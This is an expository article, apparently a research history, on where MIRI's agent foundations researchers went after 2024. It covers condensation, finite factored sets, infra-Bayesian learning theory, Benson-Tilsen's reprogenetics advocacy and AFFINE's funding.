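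According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. He prefers to explain what different minds have in common without assuming this. Demski notes that the mathematics does not yet reflect this preference, since a perfect condensation is the correct answer up to relabelling. The random walk fits Eisenstat's view better, because neither of its two descriptions is more correct than the other and people could still translate between them.

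### One notebook for each question

Demski put most of his hope for solving the problem of mismatched concepts in condensation. He had long wanted a general theory of how to organise data for use, and this was the first work he had seen that felt like progress towards one. In *Condensation and relevance*, which came out of conversations with Eisenstat, he stressed that a reader can answer typical questions from a small part of a well-condensed record.

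A reader of Demski's review doubted that the theory described concepts, because if the best arrangement was one notebook for each question, the notebooks would only be a list of answers. Someone replied in the same discussion that the best arrangement is typically something else, and that working through examples usually recovers the variables a person would want to write down. Another commenter insisted that one notebook per question always counts as perfect, which is wrong under Eisenstat's definition. In the example of the three bits, separate answers take 4 bits when a guest asks both questions, while a perfect arrangement takes 3.

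The objection is much stronger if guests can ask only one question at a time. Separate answers then take 2 bits each, no more than the three pieces do, and the theory gives no reason to find C. Demski concedes in the review that it is hard to justify letting guests ask several questions at once, except by the results it makes possible. A request for the capitals of France and Germany could count as two questions or as one longer one. He also finds the tags artificial, since a clerk might use instructions in one notebook to decide which others to fetch.

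Demski suggests fixing this by counting the bits stored as well as the bits read. In the example, this would restore the shared concept even for single questions. Separate answers take up 4 bits and the compressed file requires reading 3, while the three pieces take up only 3 bits and require reading 2. If storage and reading both count for something, the three pieces are the best option. But nobody has yet shown that an agreement theorem like Eisenstat's still holds with this change.

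Demski's other main reservation is that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. A clerk might need a million years to work out an answer from a short notebook, and the notebook would still score well. Real minds and machines have limited computation, so two of them might choose different concepts because they find different ones easy to use. The theorem cannot rule this out. One commenter thought mathematical theories of alignment often fail this way, by relying on questionable assumptions and leaving out something as important as computational limits.

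Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, which groups Eisenstat's work with Wentworth's, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full-time on the whole subject.

### Applying the score to language models

Demski hoped condensation might help researchers understand what neural networks are "thinking". They could treat the numbers inside a network as the given information and look for the pieces that organise it best. Eisenstat's paper explains what a good arrangement is but gives no procedure for finding one. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) therefore takes candidate concepts from existing methods and uses the condensation score to compare them.

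One method was the sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are each active for only a few inputs. Another was the older principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Kirchner used random directions as a control. Each feature became a yes-or-no concept with tags for the text positions it correlated with, and its usefulness depended on how many bits it saved compared with storing every word separately.

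In artificial data with seven known concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible saving, far more than the other methods. It also did best on the first eight words of 50,000 children's stories, using both a tiny model and GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Its top feature detected the opening "once upon a time there was a". On random passages from the web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner thought that word positions were probably the wrong units for such text, since a shared concept can appear at different positions in different passages.

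Principal component analysis, the older method, did better than the sparse autoencoder on a test where GPT-2 read five random words followed by a repeat of the first. GPT-2 correctly continued with the second word 75% of the time. The shared concept was the identity of the first word, one of 50 possibilities. Limited to four yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder used each to detect a single word and gave no information about most of the others. Principal component analysis divided the list into broad groups, which gave more information on average. Kirchner had expected the opposite and took the actual result as a sign that the score did not simply favor features correlated with many words.

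These experiments support using the score to compare methods, though Kirchner warned that the totals depended on several choices in the set-up. They do not test the theory's central claim, that two good arrangements contain the same concepts. Kirchner proposed testing this by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their best concepts, and the tags on them, match.

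## What became of Scott Garrabrant's and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's work

Since the team left MIRI in June 2024, Scott Garrabrant has published a paper on a theory he developed there, but little else about his later work is confirmed. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of his co-authors on "Logical Induction", gave up on solving alignment himself and now promotes genetic technology that might produce people clever enough to solve it.

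### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's last large theory at MIRI is about how to infer, from statistics alone, what came before what. It builds on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents variables as points on a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Some patterns of correlation fit only certain arrangements of arrows, so data can sometimes be used to find out which variable influenced which. But Garrabrant (2021) pointed out in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that somebody has to choose the variables first, and a doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, starts with the wrong ones. Garrabrant wanted a method that let the reasoner work out the variables too.

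Suppose someone tosses two coins, X and Y, and Z is whether the results differ. Each combination of values for X and Y picks out exactly one of the four possible outcomes, so X and Y are *factors* of the set of outcomes. The *history* of a quantity is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. The history of X is {X}, and the history of Z is {X, Y} because neither coin alone determines whether the results differ.

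Garrabrant defines time and independence from these histories:

- A quantity is earlier than another if its history is part of the other's and smaller. X is therefore earlier than Z.
- Two quantities are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. X and Y are orthogonal, but X and Z are not.

No clock is involved. X counts as earlier because, whatever order the coins land in, nobody can work out Z before X is settled.

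Orthogonality is stricter than ordinary statistical independence. If both coins are fair, X gives no information about Z, since the coins differ half the time whichever way X lands. But if Y lands heads 51% of the time, the coins differ 49% of the time when X is heads and 51% when X is tails. X and Z were independent only because Y was exactly fair. Garrabrant's main theorem is that two quantities are orthogonal exactly when they remain independent however the factors are biased, provided the factors are independent of each other. The theorem also covers independence given a further fact. For example, once someone learns that the coins match, X reveals Y, and the history of X grows to {X, Y}.

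### Working out which came first

The same set of outcomes can be factored in several ways. The outcomes of the two coin flips can be factored into X and Y, the coins themselves, but also into either coin and Z, whether the coins differ, or into a single factor with four values. A set of eight outcomes has 1,681 factorizations, and a set of twelve has more than 13 million. Mathematically, the coins are no more basic than whether they differ, so the reasoner has to use data to choose a factorization.

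For example, suppose someone finds two unlabeled columns of binary digits. One is the message a sender typed, and the other is what came out of a noisy line. The sender typed 1 for 80% of the digits, and the line flipped one digit in ten at random. The finder notices that the columns differ 10% of the time whether column A has a 0 or a 1. But they differ only 3% of the time when column B has a 1, and 31% of the time when it has a 0.

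Let E say whether the two columns differ. Garrabrant's definitions then give the order:

1. A is independent of E. Assume that this is no coincidence, so their histories have no factor in common.
2. Anyone who knows B and E can work out A. Every factor in the history of A must therefore be in the history of B or of E.
3. None of them is in the history of E, so they are all in the history of B.
4. By the same reasoning, the history of B also contains the factors of E, which A lacks. A is therefore earlier than B, and column A is the original message.

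A graph of A and B alone cannot show which came first, because an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well. E, which can be calculated from the two columns, helps determine the order, but Pearl's usual methods are not designed for variables that determine one another. The argument's weak point is the assumption in step 1. If the sender had typed equal numbers of ones and zeros, both columns would have looked independent of the errors, and the argument would have given contradictory answers.

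### Garrabrant since June 2024

About six months after the team ended, *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restated the theory in the usual language of probability and explained why causal graphs need replacing for some purposes. One example is a gas, whose temperature depends entirely on the energies of its particles. If a slightly unreliable thermometer measures the temperature, the particles' energies add no information about the reading once the temperature is known, and the temperature adds none once the energies are known. Under the rules that govern independence in a causal graph, these two facts would imply that the reading is unrelated to both the temperature and the energies. Histories avoid this mistake, so a single model can include both the particles and the temperature.

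This matters for agent foundations because an agent has to think about the world at several levels of detail. Garrabrant and colleagues hope the theory will help researchers understand neural networks and systems that reason about their own reasoning, but they do not develop either application. The theory has no confirmed practical use so far. Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens had already solved part of the problem in a method published in 2017, which covers cases with two yes-or-no variables, like the message above. Factored space models allow any number of variables, as long as each has separate, countable values.

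The paper is weak evidence of what Garrabrant was working on by then, because he had conceived the framework and first proved the main theorem years earlier. Matthias Mayer reframed the theory and found a more elegant proof, and Magdalena Wache wrote most of the text. Sam Eisenstat had contributed some of the ideas that led to the theory. Leon Lang, at the University of Amsterdam, and Holger Dell, at Goethe University Frankfurt, also helped with the paper. Garrabrant, Wache, Mayer and Eisenstat all still listed MIRI as an affiliation, which suggests that much of the work dated from before the team ended.

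Garrabrant also kept in touch with other theorists. *Announcing ILIAD* listed him as a confirmed speaker at the Iliad conference in August 2024, and *Announcing ILIAD2* listed him as a confirmed attendee for August 2025. His funding since July 2024 and any research he did in 2026 are unconfirmed. That is no reason to think he has stopped doing research, since MIRI's researchers had long published little.

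### Benson-Tilsen's change of field

Benson-Tilsen worked at MIRI for seven years from 2017, so he probably left around the time the team ended, though the exact date is unconfirmed. The details of his research there are also unconfirmed. By the end he had concluded that he was not smart enough to work out how to make AI safe, and he told Mother Jones (2026) that he doubted anyone alive was. He has since said he regrets not switching to human enhancement a decade ago.

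In late 2024 Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project with Rachel Reid, who runs its events. The project has no connection with the University of California, Berkeley, where he was once a doctoral student. It promotes *reprogenetics*, which *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* defines as the use of genetics and reproductive technology to let parents make genomic choices for their future children. Benson-Tilsen wants parents to be able to choose genes that protect against disease and genes associated with intelligence.

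In a 2025 funding application on Manifund, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, Benson-Tilsen said he had been studying the subject for three years, which means he started while he was still at MIRI and the end of the team did not cause his change of field. He asked for up to two years' salary, plus money for contractors and events. Until then he had raised nothing and was living on his savings.

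The project mostly writes, holds events and brings researchers together. Its summit in June 2025 drew more than 100 scientists, entrepreneurs and parents, and it planned another for June 2026. Benson-Tilsen has written a book on technical methods and started a series of reports on chromosome selection, which would let people combine the chromosomes with the most favourable genes. He also writes about ethics and regulation, since every developed country bans or tightly restricts editing embryos for reproduction.

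His confirmed writing about AI since he left MIRI is about strategy and forecasts. Whether he has published any more mathematical theory is unconfirmed.

Scientists doubt that anyone can do much to raise intelligence this way yet. According to a 2019 article in the journal *Cell*, parents who chose the best of five embryos could expect an average gain of only 2.5 IQ points. The psychologist Sophie von Stumm told Mother Jones that selecting embryos to get clever children is "pretty impossible" at present. Benson-Tilsen's answer is to develop stronger methods, such as growing eggs from ordinary cells and selecting over several rounds. These would give parents far more to choose from than five embryos, but they only work if genetic scores remain accurate for combinations of genes that no living person has. Rafe Kennedy, who gave the project $7,000, worried that the scores would probably stop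 being accurate if people selected too strongly on them.

### Would more geniuses make AI safer?

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, gave his reasons for moving to human intelligence amplification (HIA) in a 2025 post on his blog, *HIA and X-risk part 1*. The first is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he considers the best thinker on the subject, recommends it. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists Benson-Tilsen's survey of enhancement methods in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*. His change of field therefore brought him closer to the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, who had set up the team.

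He also asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. If it would not, then more intelligence could fail to help only if the present level were exactly the best one, which he thinks is unlikely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped devise this argument, known as the reversal test. It shifts the burden of proof but does not show that the present level isn't the best, and Benson-Tilsen himself says it is not really a proof.

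Benson-Tilsen accepts that some of the new geniuses would build dangerous AI, but he thinks extra intelligence would help safety more. People can make AI more powerful by trial and error, but they have to understand the safety problem in advance, because they would not get a second attempt if a machine cleverer than people turned against them. He also expects sufficiently clever researchers to recognise the danger and refuse to continue, or at least to find it harder to dismiss warnings from people plainly cleverer than they are.

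Kennedy was less sure. He suspected that the mathematician John von Neumann might have worked on making AI more powerful, and that children only slightly cleverer than von Neumann might do the same. Benson-Tilsen himself argues elsewhere that AGI is probably not close because researchers still lack essential ideas. If so, a generation of geniuses might supply those ideas as well as the ones needed for safety. His case therefore depends on safety needing the extra intelligence more than AGI development does, which is plausible but hard to test.

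### Whether the children would grow up in time

Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT (2026), called for more resources for reprogenetics in *New cause area*. A reader replied that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges in *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* that his work is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years.

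He thinks people are too confident that it will. In his view, current AI systems get most of their abilities from the human work they were trained on, and they are still much worse than people at learning from few examples and inventing good new concepts. New results in AI could quickly weaken this part of his argument.

His main reply would survive even fairly short forecasts. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives, if it has not arrived already, and that enhanced people would eventually remove the danger. If they did so in 40 years instead of 50, the benefit would be the chance that AGI would otherwise have arrived in between:

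0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.05

That is a reduction of about 5 percentage points in the risk of extinction, assuming that AGI would kill everyone. With a 10% chance each year, the reduction is about 1 point, which he still considers very valuable.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the assumptions that enhanced people would solve the problem and that work done now would bring the solution forward by ten years. If the work brought the solution forward from year 50 to year 49, the benefit would be about 0.4 points at the lower annual risk and 0.06 points at the higher one. A project run by two people might achieve less than that. At a 20% annual risk, even a ten-year gain would be worth only about 0.01 points, because AGI would almost certainly have arrived before year 40.

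Benson-Tilsen also supports a halt to AGI development, and his argument is stronger if governments achieve one. If enhanced people are the only lasting solution, producing them a year earlier is worth as much as extending the halt by a year.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts it would be faster without enormous investment. Researchers can study the genes of people who are already alive, but they would have to test each treatment for adult brains over months or years, and adult brains have lost much of their flexibility. He says he would probably leave reprogenetics to join an effort to enhance adults if it were on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

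## Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's two-person laboratory

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had their own research agenda and continued with it after MIRI's agent foundations team ended in June 2024. Their group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), is trying to build a theory of agents from the mathematics of learning. MIRI had paid Kosoy as a research associate, but she was not on the team. By May 2024 she was an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, according to Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, so she already had a second funder when Demski had to start looking for one.

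Kosoy took a degree in mathematics and then worked for many years in software, mostly in computer vision. She came across a paper on artificial general intelligence by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. She told Petillo that she understood the danger from AI once she saw AI as mathematics, because nothing in the equations for an ideal agent makes it care about people. She did research in her spare time and wrote about it on the forum LessWrong until MIRI offered to pay her. Money from the Long-Term Future Fund later let her do research full-time.

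Kosoy also went back to university. She wrote her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem with support from MIRI and the charity Effective Ventures. She is now a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa, where she does the same research as she does for CORAL, and she directs AI research at ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit. Her papers go through peer review at machine learning journals and conferences, where reviewers can check whether a theorem is correct and interesting but not whether it will make AI safer.

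Appel has worked with Kosoy since at least 2020, when they introduced infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind much of CORAL's work. Whether Appel ever held a position at MIRI or received a grant from it is unconfirmed.

### Five funders and an unanswered appeal

CORAL's founding date is also unconfirmed. Both researchers named it as an affiliation on papers in June 2025. That year the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended a $140,000 grant to CORAL through the charity Ashgro, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI sat on the six-person panel that contributed $47,000 of this, but their individual ratings of CORAL are not public. In the same round, SFF recommended $593,000 for an "Eisenstat Research Program", presumably Sam Eisenstat's, to be split equally between MIRI and Ashgro on its behalf.

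Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, asked donors on Manifund to pay for a third researcher for about a year. She reported that the group had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The money came from five places:

- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research agency
- a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes
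- the Long-Term Future Fund
- MIRI
- SFF

MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund had given their money to Kosoy personally. The appeal raised nothing, and nobody commented on it. Demski had received money through Manifund, but he had found his donor before using the site to transfer it.

The appeal is undated but was online by March 2026. Kosoy probably wrote it in 2025 or early 2026, since the earliest known mentions of CORAL are from 2025. If so, most or all of the year it describes came after the team ended, and MIRI was probably still paying for theoretical research by someone outside its staff. However, MIRI could have paid just before June 2024, and the amount is unconfirmed.

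CORAL may have found its third researcher anyway, in Vinayak Pathak. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) lists CORAL as his only affiliation, but does not say whether it employs him. Kosoy and Pathak thank ARIA and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving for support, and do not mention MIRI.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy set out her programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, in 2018 and revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She wants a theory of agents precise enough for people to prove that an AI design is safe under stated assumptions. Cryptographers already work this way. Their proofs can't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password, so people still have to check that the assumptions hold in practice. Kosoy thinks such a proof is much better than a chain of informal arguments, any of which could be wrong or hide an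 assumption.

Kosoy argues that every basic question about agency matters for safety. If nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI system that lacks it is probably too weak to protect people from dangerous AI. A system that has it is probably unsafe, because very few possible goals are good for people, and designers who overlook something important are likely to miss them. This argument is a reason to study everything about agency, but it gives little help in deciding what to study first.

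Like MIRI's 2014 agenda, Kosoy's begins with AIXI and what it lacks. She wants a guarantee that an agent will learn, meaning that whichever of its hypotheses is true, it will eventually do almost as well as if it had known the true one from the start. The total reward it loses by not knowing is its *regret*. Several things can make low regret impossible.

One is a trap, meaning a mistake that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons. One leads to permanent happiness and the other to permanent ruin, and the agent can't find out which is which before pressing. Whichever it presses, there is a possible world in which it loses everything.

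Another is a password. Suppose an agent gets a reward only for entering the right 20 binary digits, and has to start again after each wrong attempt. A few lines are enough to describe the game, including the password, but the agent will need about half a million attempts on average, so a simple world can still take a very long time to learn.

CORAL's papers deal mainly with a different difficulty. Guarantees for learners usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, but an embedded agent is too small to hold a complete description of the world. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent cannot even have a perfect model of itself, because trying to predict itself would lead to a kind of infinite loop. Likewise, if two agents each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither ever finishes. The reflective oracles that Jessica Taylor worked on at MIRI avoid the loop,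 but only if all the agents use the same oracle, so somebody would have to design them to be compatible.

### Guessing a coin

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can be true without describing everything. The agent judges each act by how well it would do under the worst distribution in the set.

Suppose an agent wins a prize of 1 for correctly guessing how a coin lands. It knows only that the chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Its average prize depends on how it guesses:

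| Way of guessing | If the chance of heads is 0.4 | If it is 0.7 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Always tails | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Heads or tails at random, evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The even mix has the best guarantee. If the agent guessed heads 60% of the time, it would win only 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 on average when the chance of heads was 0.4.

An ordinary Bayesian agent would combine all the possibilities into one probability. If it considered every chance between 0.4 and 0.7 equally likely, it would put the probability of heads at 0.55 and always guess heads. It would expect to win 0.55 on average, but would win only 0.4 if the chance of heads were really 0.4.

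The guarantee of 0.5 holds only if the chance of heads is fixed before the agent picks its guess at random. An opponent who saw the guess first could choose a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads whenever the agent guessed heads, and one with a 0.7 chance whenever it guessed tails. The even mix would then win with probability ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.35, while always guessing heads would win with probability 0.4. CORAL's recent papers assume this stronger opponent, so that their results still hold when the world reacts to what the agent does.

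The idea of planning for the worst distribution in a set dates back at least to 1989, when the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from assumptions about reasonable preferences. Kosoy and Appel are trying to turn it into a theory of how agents learn.

### Learning which hypothesis is true

Suppose the agent also has a second hypothesis, that the chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.2. If this hypothesis is true, the agent should guess tails, which guarantees 0.8. If the original hypothesis is true, the best guarantee under the harsher rule is 0.4, from guessing heads. The agent has to find out which hypothesis is true, and its regret is how far its winnings fall short of the guarantee for that hypothesis. The chance of heads may change from toss to toss within the true range, and the agent does not have to predict the changes.

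*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. The robot might learn fixed probabilities for how objects move, but only a range of possibilities for what the people around it will do, especially since they may react to it unpredictably.

Kosoy's master's thesis applied this approach to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees the results. She proved that for a large class of these problems, an agent can keep its regret from growing faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Over a million rounds, it would lose some multiple of 1,000.

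Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to multi-step decisions. They proved upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds do not match, but they show which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. Part of their method imitates a prediction market, as logical induction does. They did not try to make the method fast enough to run on a real computer, and they left open whether a fast method exists.

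Kosoy and Pathak found a fast method for one special case. The options and the outcomes are points in two balls, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that restrict the average outcome of each option. In the simplest version, the learner goes through the following steps:

1. It keeps a region containing the combinations of option and outcome that it currently treats as possible. The region starts small.
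2. It picks the option whose worst outcome in the region is best, and plays it for a whole block of rounds. If the region contains no outcome at all for some option, it tries that option instead.
3. It averages the outcomes. If the average is outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it.

Each enlargement is so big that there can only be a few. In all the other full blocks, the learner had already allowed for the average outcome, so it loses little. Over T rounds, the learner's regret is about T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. An improved version ends a block as soon as there is enough evidence that the region is too small. This reduces the regret to about √T, or 1,000, and no method can do much better.

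Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, which found it after they gave it their accumulated notes. They proved the earlier result mostly by themselves. AI models also drafted the detailed proofs in the appendix, and Kosoy and Pathak revised them over many rounds.

They also proved that small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, which almost certainly means no fast method can solve every case. This happens, for example, if the outcomes fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent instead of a ball. In another example, an agent that knows the true hypothesis can easily find the best option, but learning the hypothesis is still hard. An agent in the real world would therefore need its surroundings to have some other helpful structure. Kosoy and Pathak leave open what that structure might be.

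### Agents that meet other agents

These results contribute to multi-agent theory, one of the three areas Kosoy listed in her appeal. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn limits on what another agent will do and plan for the worst behaviour within those limits, without needing to simulate the other agent in full.

This guarantee may still be disappointing in the prisoner's dilemma that Critch studied, where a player who knows nothing about the other can guarantee 1 point by defecting and none by cooperating. Two such players both defect and get 1 point each, whereas Critch's programs cooperate and get 2 each. To do as well, an infra-Bayesian agent would need a hypothesis that connects the other player's choice with its own. Kosoy hopes that a sound account of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently will lead to better advice for such cases, but this is not yet a result.

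### Learning the world in parts

A second area, compositional learning, is about how an agent can learn faster because the patterns in the world are made of simpler parts. Kosoy thinks such a theory might explain why deep learning works so well on new examples, or lead to competitive methods that people understand better.

In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy studies a learner that predicts a set of possible results instead of a single one. For example, a learner might know the laws of physics that limit where a car can go next, but not be able to predict whether the driver will accelerate. Its prediction is correct only if the set contains the actual result and every other result in the set was also possible.

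Predicting sets can be much harder than ordinary prediction. Suppose one of 100 switches always shows 1, and the others can show either 0 or 1. If the learner predicts that a switch will show 1 and it shows 0, the learner has made a mistake and ruled out only that switch. If the learner predicts "0 or 1" for the switch that always shows 1, that is also a mistake, but nobody tells it. An opponent who chooses the switches and their results can force the learner to make 99 mistakes. With 100 ordinary hypotheses, each of which gives a single answer, a good learner never makes more than six.

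In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy proved that the number of mistakes even the best learner must make can grow in only three ways as the number of predictions increases. Depending on the hypotheses, it stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as the square root of the number of predictions, or grows in proportion to that number. In a forum discussion of the paper, she called it her "first rigorous foray into compositional learning theory", though she was already more optimistic about other approaches to the subject.

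The third area is agents that reason about their own reasoning. Kosoy expects this work to cover logical uncertainty, self-improvement, and the avoidance of traps, which are mistakes that can't be undone. None of the papers above solves the problem of traps, and that is a serious gap in a theory meant to prevent catastrophes. In the bandit problems, a learner that makes a bad choice still has the same guarantee in the next round.

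### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's proposed method for making AI safe, Physicalist Superimitation, is still a conjecture. She designed it to let an AI system reliably learn its user's values and act on them. She called it "hypothesized" in 2023 and presented it in her Manifund appeal as one of the possible methods.

The method depends on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of the theory in which the agent has no special place in the universe. AIXI, by contrast, describes every hypothesis in terms of its own actions and observations. Scientists look for simple laws about particles or fields, but those laws would be very complicated if restated as predictions about the colour at each point on a person's retina. An agent that describes hypotheses as AIXI does can therefore misjudge which theories are simple.

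A system that acts on people's values must also be able to have goals about things it never observes, such as how many people have malaria. It must also infer people's goals from their behaviour, which is difficult because any behaviour, however foolish, is ideal for someone whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. Stuart Armstrong, once a research associate at MIRI, and Sören Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that behaviour alone essentially cannot reveal a person's goals, but Kosoy thinks it can.

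Results on regret could eventually help with part of this by showing whether a system would have enough information to learn someone's values in a reasonable time. But the theorems of 2025 and 2026 assume that someone has already specified the agent's rewards or standards of success. They do not show how to specify human values or prove that Physicalist Superimitation would work.

### The objection that theory will come too late

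Some people doubt that this work is relevant to the AI that engineers build. A reader of *Ambiguous Online Learning* asked why making superintelligent AI safe would require inventing such a theory, and Kosoy pointed to her agenda. She had already told Petillo that nobody has a good mathematical explanation of why deep learning works, and that she hopes to add one to her theory once somebody finds it. She does not assume that today's methods will lead to AGI. She also wants the theory to cover people, so it can describe how a machine might learn their values.

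Petillo asked whether it helps that AI systems learn from human writing. Kosoy thought it did, but she doubted that they would keep behaving well in situations far outside their training. A system able to defend people against dangerous AI would have to make long-term plans better than any human, and it could not learn to do that from human examples.

The main objection is that the theory will not be ready in time, which is also what led MIRI to end its team. Kosoy replied in the interview that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably still several decades away, and that forecasts of ten years or less were "a little extreme". This is the weaker part of her answer after the progress of the past two years, and whether she still believes it is unconfirmed. She also argued that regulation to delay dangerous AI would only provide time, and that developing theory was the most important use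 of that time. This argument can hold even if her forecast is wrong, but only if the delay is long or research speeds up.

Kosoy hoped to speed up the research by recruiting more people. Soares had argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme helps little. Kosoy replied in 2023 that her agenda had many problems that people could work on at the same time, and ALTER announced a prize for work on them. She has since looked for people to mentor, with calls in February 2025 and January 2026 listed on *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, and has taught at an AFFINE seminar. ALTER (2025) reported that she was working with "several others", but CORAL still had two members when she wrote her hiring appeal, so her claim that more people would make the work go much faster has had little testing.

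AI may provide some of the help she has struggled to recruit, as GPT-6 Astra did with the paper on bandits. But AI's ability to improve a theorem in learning theory is also a reason to doubt that dangerous AI is decades away.

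## Attempts to give the dispersed researchers a shared home

In June 2024, before the team left MIRI, people who wanted its work to continue were discussing where it could go. One of them was the supporter who had drafted an open letter against the decision and then come to favour separation. For a few weeks, this supporter had been trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship and advising the researchers on how to form an organisation. The plan seemed likely to work for most of them as individuals, but they had not agreed on a leadership structure or an agenda. The supporter expected an umbrella organisation to host each researcher separately at first, and hoped it would later become a more organised team.

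Another commenter liked the umbrella but thought the researchers should explore on their own rather than try to agree on an agenda, with help for those who wanted to work together. If they converged later, the commenter thought that would be a good sign, because their research would have led them there. The commenter thought administration clearly did need organising, though. The supporter mostly agreed, adding that a common direction wasn't worth keeping people from the work that seemed most promising to them.

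The value of a shared agenda depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which research will succeed. If nobody can, five people are more likely to find the right problem by working on five different ones, but each line of work then depends on a single person. Demski, for example, was working on tiling almost alone. A shared agenda would have given him colleagues who could check his proofs, and it might have helped donors see what they were paying for. But MIRI had not imposed a single agenda in the team's last years, so the researchers would have had to create one while looking for salaries.

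### AFFINE's grants

The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) came closest to giving the former MIRI researchers a shared home. Someone involved later wrote that it had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) on behalf of several of them and received relatively little money. It still looked as though individuals would have to apply for funding separately. The same person hoped that a more structured organisation would appear, or that someone would join AFFINE and make it a better home for the research.

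In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended two grants to AFFINE, with the charity Ashgro as fiscal sponsor. They came to $244,000, or about 0.7% of the money recommended in that round.

| Recommended by | "Technical Research" | "Algorithm Design" |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $43,000 | $0 |
| Freedom Track | $97,000 | $64,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 |
| Average of all the evaluators | $25,000 | $15,000 |
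| Total | $165,000 | $79,000 |

Twelve evaluators took part, six in the Main Track and three in each of the other two tracks. Each estimated how much good each additional dollar would do for an applicant. The first $50,000 might keep a researcher in the field, while the next $50,000 might only make that person's life easier. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, decided how far to defer to each evaluator. SFF also created an artificial evaluator by averaging the estimates of all twelve. An applicant's total is the sum of what the three tracks and this artificial evaluator recommended, so AFFINE could receive money even though the Fairness Track recommended nothing for it.

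The Freedom Track supplied two thirds of AFFINE's total. The Main Track, whose evaluators included Soares and Bourgon of MIRI, gave much less. Evaluators in that round often supported projects outside their track's theme, so the Freedom Track's support doesn't mean that its evaluators considered the research to be about freedom. They also recommended about $14M in total, far more than the $2M to $4M SFF had expected.

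It is unconfirmed who AFFINE's two grants supported. They totaled $244,000, enough to pay 1.7 researchers for a year at the $144,000 Demski had budgeted for himself. Some theorists secured larger recommendations by applying under their own names. SFF recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth and $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program. MIRI was one of the two charities due to receive the Eisenstat money, a year after it had refused to act as fiscal sponsor for the whole team.

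Ashgro had meanwhile taken over much of the administrative work that the supporter had wanted an umbrella organisation to do. It handled the grants to AFFINE, CORAL and Eisenstat, as well as several for projects unrelated to agent foundations. Researchers could therefore get a legal home without a specialised institution. They still lacked a common employer, and AFFINE did not have enough money to become one.

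For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20M to $40M and announce its decisions throughout the autumn. It expected main-round results in September. Whether AFFINE received any money is unconfirmed.

### From hosting researchers to training newcomers

Mateusz Bagiński created AFFINE and runs it with Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer of Orthogonal, another alignment group. By 2026 AFFINE was training potential researchers. It held a seminar from 28 April to 28 May in Hostačov, near Prague, and covered meals and accommodation. Demand was high enough that Bagiński and Roberts added a branch for remote applicants, which they announced in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*.

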